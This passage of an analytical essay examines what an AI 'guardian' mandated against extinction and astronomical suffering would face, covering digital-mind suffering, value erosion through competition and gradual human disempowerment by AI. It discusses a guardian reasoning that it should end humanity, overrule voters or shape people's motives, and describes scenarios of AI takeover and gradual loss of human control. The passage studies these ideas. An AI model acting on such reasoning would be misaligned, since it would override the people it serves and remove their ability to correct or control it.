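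The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that digital minds trapped in suffering subroutines could not advocate for themselves. A tortured prisoner may escape or smuggle out a letter, but a program has only the connections its owner gives it, so it may be unable to alert the guardian. The guardian could look for large computers by their electricity use and heat. But a computer simulating the weather might use as much power as one simulating torture, so the guardian would have to read the programs. It would then also see the trade secrets, private messages and political plans that passed through the same machines.

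Reading a program might not reveal whether it can suffer. Baumann, in his FAQ, imagines someone replacing a brain's neurons one by one with computer chips that do the same job. It is hard to say when the brain would stop feeling, which gives some reason to think that a machine could feel but doesn't help the guardian identify which machines do. Sotala and Gloor point out that the number of sufferers depends on what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI might create huge numbers of sufferers without trying. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, there may be few.

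Failing to recognise consciousness in AI systems is much more dangerous for them than wrongly attributing it to them. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) compares four situations, in which AI systems either are or are not conscious and society either does or does not believe they are. It rates the risk of AI suffering as highest where the systems are conscious and society largely fails to recognise it. It rates the risk as low, but not zero, where they are not conscious, because suffering might not require consciousness.

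The guardian therefore needs a threshold for acting under uncertainty. Suppose that a data centre runs a trillion copies of a program, and the guardian sees a 1% chance that programs of this kind suffer. The expected number of sufferers is

0.01 × 10¹² = 10¹⁰

which is more than the number of people alive. If the guardian acts on expected numbers, it must shut the data centre down, although there is a 99% chance that nobody there is suffering. If it acts only when suffering is more likely than not, it must leave the centre alone, and would do so even if there were a trillion times as many copies.

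Acting on expected numbers also leads to what Rozas calls the problem of fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome overrides everything else. If there were a one in a billion chance that some trivial program suffered, 10²⁵ copies would contain an expected 10¹⁶ sufferers, so the guardian might end up policing software as simple as spreadsheets. Rozas knows of no good alternative to expected value that avoids this. The mandate could require the guardian to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary.

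This search is easier in some ways than the search for an engineered pathogen. A small laboratory can make a virus that kills everyone, whereas astronomical suffering requires a great deal of hardware, so the guardian can ignore most small computers. The guardian must also stop the virus before anyone releases it, but it can still prevent most of the suffering if it finds the computation soon after it begins running.

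The harder part for the guardian is knowing when it has found suffering. Repeated tests can clear most of the harmless laboratories if the tests' errors are independent. But if the guardian's theory of suffering is wrong, every test based on it will repeat the same mistake. The guardian can also learn from an outbreak that it misjudged a laboratory. No comparable event would show that it had misjudged a program, since a program that suffers in silence might behave exactly like one that feels nothing.

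A guardian could reduce the inspection by approving designs instead of watching every program. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds motivated by "gradients of bliss". These minds would respond to greater and lesser degrees of happiness and never need to suffer. The guardian could allow large-scale use of such designs and prohibit the rest. It would have less to watch, but it would be regulating how everyone builds artificial minds and would still have to search for unapproved ones.

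The guardian would also have to inspect itself. Superintelligent AIs might create simulations of human beings detailed enough to be conscious, study how they react, and then destroy them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. Baumann suggests that an AI might do this to predict what other agents will do. A guardian trying to identify future terrorists or dictators would have that motive, so even its efforts to prevent extinction could create suffering on a vast scale.

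### When the two clauses conflict

If the guardian must prevent both extinction and astronomical suffering, the clauses can give opposite orders. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, some of them wonderful and some full of unprecedented suffering. The tickets are worth buying, on their account, only if

R > N

where R is the amount of happiness we expect for each unit of suffering, and N is the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. If R is 1,000, survival is well worth having for someone who treats the two as equal, with N at 1. For someone who puts N at 10,000, extinction would be better. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put R at a million, which they think is far too high. On views that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, even a million would not be enough.

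On such views, Greaves's formula also breaks down, because it uses the badness of extinction as its benchmark. Suppose that the expected value of the future is −50 and extinction is worth 0. The formula counts an event as a catastrophe if the loss it causes exceeds

0.5 × (−50 − 0) = −25

Helping somebody across the road causes a loss of 0, which is above the threshold of −25, so it counts as an existential catastrophe, while extinction, with a "loss" of −50, does not. Greaves recognises that people who do not think extinction very bad would need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be.

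The conflict can arise even if the guardian holds no such view. A guardian told to make astronomical suffering as unlikely as possible would have a reason to let an extinction-level virus spread, because an extinct humanity could not build computers. Under the first clause, it would have to stop the virus. Some outcomes are ruled out by both clauses, such as a takeover by an AI that kills everyone and then fills space with suffering workers of its own. But a guardian that applied maxipok to the suffering clause alone might conclude that it should itself end humanity.

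Althaus and Gloor do not draw that conclusion, although they want people to give suffering much more attention. They urge those who share their concern to compromise with people who want humanity to have a cosmic future, partly because other moral views may be legitimate and partly because both groups gain by cooperating. Sotala and Gloor likewise recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

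If the guardian took this literally as a rule, it would forbid almost everything, since even deflecting an asteroid slightly raises the chance of later suffering by keeping people alive. The rule would need an exception that bars the guardian from causing or allowing extinction as a way to prevent suffering. People with strongly suffering-focused views would give up a lot by accepting that exception, but in return they would get a guardian that searched for hidden suffering, which none of the three readings reliably provides.

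Another reply is to limit the clause to outcomes that nearly everyone rejects. According to Sotala and Gloor, a classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering, might accept an astronomical or even a net suffering outcome in exchange for greater happiness, but would want to avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances. People who give priority to suffering would agree. This narrower clause would cover the sadist if he had enough victims, but it would cover the hidden computations only if the suffering minds outnumbered all the happy people who would ever live.

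A clause based on rights would protect smaller groups. Sotala and Gloor suggest that enormous suffering with no meaningful option to escape could violate a mind's right to autonomy. The mandate could prohibit creating minds in that condition, however much happiness existed elsewhere. But if the prohibition applied to even a single mind, the guardian would have to search every computer capable of running one. Limiting it to large numbers of minds would again require a threshold.

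Any such clause also creates risks. An AI that aims to reduce suffering gives its rivals a reason to create suffering to coerce it. A guardian that nobody could overpower would be less vulnerable, but someone could still hide a computer and threaten to run programs on it that would suffer. An error could also reverse the guardian's goal. Sotala and Gloor report Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to build AIs that lack the information needed to identify outcomes worse than death, so that a reversed goal could not lead to them. But a guardian that has to recognise suffering in any program would need much of that information.

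## Value erosion through competition

In the last of the six test cases, competition slowly displaces human values. Everyone does what they must to keep up with everyone else, and eventually the things people care about are gone. The guardian has no program to stop or owner to identify, as it would if it found a computer full of tortured minds.

### What fast copying would change

Bostrom outlined the argument in an appendix to his 2002 paper and developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to better things so far and will continue to. He thinks the past record is weak evidence for this view, partly because it is subject to the same survivorship bias as humanity's record of surviving natural hazards.

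The argument starts from how slowly humans reproduce. A couple can have about one child a year, the child takes around 15 years to mature, and few people try to have as many children as possible. An upload, meaning a human mind transferred to a computer, could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

No economy could keep up with unchecked copying of uploads. Average income can rise only while output grows faster than population. Even a civilisation that spread through space in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources roughly in proportion to the square of time, whereas the number of uploads would grow exponentially. Without limits on copying, uploads would multiply until they had little more than they needed to survive.

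Under such competition, agents could spend hardly anything on unproductive activities without falling behind. In the 2002 appendix, Bostrom calls agents who do spend on them "hobbyists". Their rivals, here called maximisers, put everything into growth and gradually overtake them. Play presumably evolved because it was once useful, but the activities that are useful in future may be ones that nobody values, and may not involve consciousness.

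The 2004 paper describes two ways this could end. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads outsource more and more of their thinking. They leave arithmetic to a specialist firm that does it better, and personal decisions to a hired module that can read their goals and manage their affairs. An upload that insists on thinking for itself is like someone who knits their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors outcompete it. Eventually the economy may consist of modules trading with one another, with no conscious being left to benefit. Bostrom worries that the machines replacing biological humans would lack consciousness; he does not object to the replacement itself.

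In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious, but they have lost humour, love, art, games and friendship. They work without a break at dull, repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Civilisation does not collapse in either scenario. The first still counts as extinction under Greaves's wording because no sentient life survives, so even an AI with the narrowest mandate might have to prevent it. The second counts as an existential catastrophe only if the term is defined as a loss of potential.

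Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that art and humour would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. First, much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. Second, an auditing firm could inspect a mind directly, which might take far fewer resources than judging it by its poetry. Third, some displays have little value in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

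### A one-point difference in growth

Suppose that hobbyists own 99% of the world's wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while maximisers own the other 1% and increase it by 3%. After t years the hobbyists' share is

(99 × 1.02ᵗ) / (99 × 1.02ᵗ + 1.03ᵗ)

| Years | Hobbyists' share | Hobbyists' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 97% | 7 times |
| 500 | 43% | 20,000 times |
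| 1,000 | 0.6% | 400 million times |

The share never falls by more than a quarter of a percentage point in a year, so nobody could point to a date on which the catastrophe happened. With uploads, the process could be much faster. If the maximisers' population doubled every 10 days and the hobbyists' every 20, the hobbyists' share would fall from 99% to 0.6% in about nine months.

The hobbyists in the table are richer at each date than at the last, so their loss is only relative. Bostrom distinguishes this from absolute loss, in which a group's possessions shrink until it dies out. Growth would eventually stop because the resources within reach are finite, and any further fall in the hobbyists' share would then be an absolute loss.

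A falling share of resources can be harmless. Bostrom points out that robots that own property but feel nothing could benefit the hobbyists overall if the robots increased the total resources available. Suppose the hobbyists begin by owning all 100 units of existing resources. Robots then open up regions that nobody else could have reached, raising the total to 10,000 units, of which the hobbyists own 300. Their share has fallen to 3%, but they have three times as much as before and have lost no opportunity.

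Now suppose the hobbyists could have settled those regions themselves, only more slowly. They still end up with 300 of the 10,000 units, but have lost 97% of what they could have had. If the robots' use of the rest is worthless, this is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold for a large loss is 50% or 90%. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom likewise says that a purely relative decline is a whimper if the lost potential is great enough.

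The result also depends on the value of the winners' lives. If each unit in the maximisers' hands produces 60% as much value as it would in the hobbyists', the future retains

0.03 + (0.97 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

or 61% of its possible value, and the loss of 39% is below either threshold. A guardian therefore cannot tell whether competition is destroying humanity's potential until it has decided how good the competitors' lives are.

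Greaves's definition creates a further difficulty because it compares an event with what we already expect. If the guardian were almost certain that erosion would happen, erosion would not count as a catastrophe, just as settling for a mediocre future does not count as one when nothing better was likely. The mandate could instead use a future in which someone controlled competition as the baseline, but the guardian would then have to do more than prevent sudden losses.

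### Changing what competition rewards

The guardian might try to stop maximisers from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent random mutations when minds are copied, but Bostrom argues that this would not be enough. Minds also change as they learn, enhance themselves and exchange parts with others, and preventing every unwanted result might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

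The remaining option is to change the conditions under which hobbyists and maximisers compete. A ban on outsourcing would be simple but wasteful, because many tasks are done best that way. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the qualities we value, perhaps with a ban on the most dangerous types. In the growth example, a tax that took a third of the maximisers' yearly gains would reduce their growth to 2% and hold both groups' shares steady.

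A single country that taxed its maximisers would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would then operate between countries instead of within them. The country might foresee this and abandon the policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution. He allows that a singleton might instead emerge from a war, if the winning alliance could bind its members permanently and some hobbyists had joined it in time. But he considers that route destructive and risky.

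A guardian already has the necessary power. To use it for this purpose, it would have to monitor:

- reproduction and copying, to learn which kinds of mind are multiplying
- trade, to see what people are outsourcing and who profits
- settlement, to stop maximisers from claiming most of space first

The guardian would also have to distinguish maximisers from people who play for pleasure, because a maximiser would have a reason to disguise work as play to claim the subsidy. It would need to know what people do for pleasure and whether they enjoy it. For distant colonies, Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and requiring them to pass it on to their descendants. The guardian would then be designing the settlers' motives as well as policing their behaviour.

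The guardian can stop work on an asteroid once it has been deflected, but it would have to keep the tax in place indefinitely. If the guardian suspended the tax for a century when the two groups were equal, the hobbyists' share would fall from 50% to 27%. It would also have to keep adjusting the rate as maximisers found new ways to grow. Managing competition therefore means setting economic policy permanently, whereas a guardian can block a pathogen and leave most of the economy alone.

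The guardian could instead act once, very early. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom warns that near-term choices may commit us to this path, and that preventing the process from starting may be the only feasible way to avoid a whimper. The guardian might therefore ban minds from copying themselves, before any upload has done so. It would still have to enforce the ban, and if the ban kept humanity from developing into posthumanity, it could itself be an existential catastrophe on the potential reading.

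Bostrom says we have no strong reason to assume that what we value will survive competition, but he does not claim that competition will destroy it.

### Property rights as a lighter remedy

A guardian that only enforced property rights would be much closer to the spirit of a threat-blocking mandate. Hobbyists could keep what they had and spend it as they liked, however small their share became. Few people today, after all, think investment must be taxed to ensure that people keep consuming.

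Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail. Powerful maximisers could rob the hobbyists openly or get laws passed in their own favour, and even perfect enforcement of property rights would not protect unowned regions of space. The hobbyists' own values might also change over time. Finally, the survival of hobbyists is a public good. A million people might want them to exist in the distant future, yet each might contribute nothing because one contribution would make so little difference.

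A guardian could deal with the first problem better than any government. It could prevent theft and assign shares of unclaimed space before anyone set out, without deciding how the owners should live. It could leave the public good to a voluntary fund that each person contributes to only if enough others do.

Changing values are harder to deal with. Bostrom mentions voluntary "safety pacts", in which an upload authorises a trusted copy of itself to reverse any self-modification that it would not have approved of beforehand. This would let people protect their values without the guardian choosing values for them. But the people most tempted to become maximisers would be the least likely to sign.

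### Whether people should choose the future at all

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Under this definition, the result need not be bad. Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory, and nearly everyone eventually became a farmer. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced.

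A guardian that protected the hunter-gatherers' way of life would have taxed or forbidden farming. It would have spared many generations a worse diet, but also prevented everything that farming later made possible. This would have been right by the values of the time but disastrously wrong by those of most people now. A guardian that protected today's favourite activities would lock in whatever we happened to value when we switched it on, and could make the same mistake.

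The economist Robin Hanson is more sympathetic to competitive futures. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploads too fast for ordinary humans to compete in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) recounts how competition there produces a population of mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Copies of human minds might still have lives worth living. Assadi notes that futurist writers disagree about how good life in such a world would be, and that digital minds might evolve to enjoy their work more, or to fear underperforming more.

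Hanson also worries about what happens without competition. He has argued that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot as they age, and that a world government with no rivals might too. In his work on "cultural drift", he warns that if competition no longer weeds out harmful customs, the damage could eventually be catastrophic. On this view, a guardian that protected hobbyists too well might preserve customs that make their lives worse. That is a good reason to let communities compete and borrow from one another, but it does not show that the fittest way of life will be a good one. Assadi likewise argues that competition has produced much that is good, but that fitness and moral value are different properties.

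Assadi also disputes that a single authority is the only remedy, and names two others. Strong multilateral coordination might be enough. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day and policed the arrangement themselves. A strong defensive advantage might also let groups ignore their competitors, as the sea once protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farmers. In either case, a guardian could help by verifying promises or strengthening defences, without having to run the economy.

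If erosion is inevitable without at least one of these three conditions, its probability, supposing that nothing destroys us first, is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each term assumes that the earlier conditions have failed too. Assadi gives no figures. If each probability is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. To bring this minimum below 1%, each condition would need about a 79% chance of holding where the earlier ones had failed. Even then the true probability could be higher, since a world government might exist and not control competition, or might control it for a million years and then break up.

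### When AI replaces human participation

Kulveit and colleagues give a version of the argument that does not require uploads or minds with unusual values. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers, strikers and taxpayers.

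States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens than states that live on taxing them. A state that taxed mainly AI profits could also become less responsive. In culture, a harmful ideology used to need living followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without them. The paper gives Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example of a pattern that machines help to spread. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and other companies' systems then proved easy to push into similar behaviour.

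The competitive pressure is the same as in Bostrom's argument. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that gives up the benefits of AI falls behind its rivals. Nobody has to intend the result, and every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues also separate relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be rich, perhaps because they own capital or receive a basic income, but they no longer direct the economy. They count this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if the definition includes lost potential, but absolute disempowerment could end in extinction.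 They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

Property rights offer less protection here than they might seem to. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

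Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting the process by measuring AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of legislation, which indicates whether people can still understand it. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect most of these restrictions to work only temporarily, because the incentive to evade a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

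*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Much of its remedy is downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. That would help against absolute disempowerment, but people who lived on state payments would still have little power over the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, which gains leverage over everyone it supports.

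Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the driver of events and leave out conflict. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that could stop the decline, so the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they believe a technology will do, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI could therefore produce mass movements and political upheaval well before AI replaces most workers.

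The objection is strongest for the early stages, when a strike or an election can still change a government's course. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They add that a state with automated surveillance and security forces might be able to prevent protests. If both sides are right, the outcome depends on whether opposition becomes effective before people lose the means to enforce their demands.

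A guardian that tried to prevent disempowerment by setting taxes, approving each use of AI and managing the spread of ideas would leave people with even less influence over the economy, culture and the state. It could instead publish the measurements, protect elections and the right to strike, and leave the decisions to voters. But voters might choose convenience over influence at every step, and the guardian would then have to decide whether to overrule them to preserve their influence.
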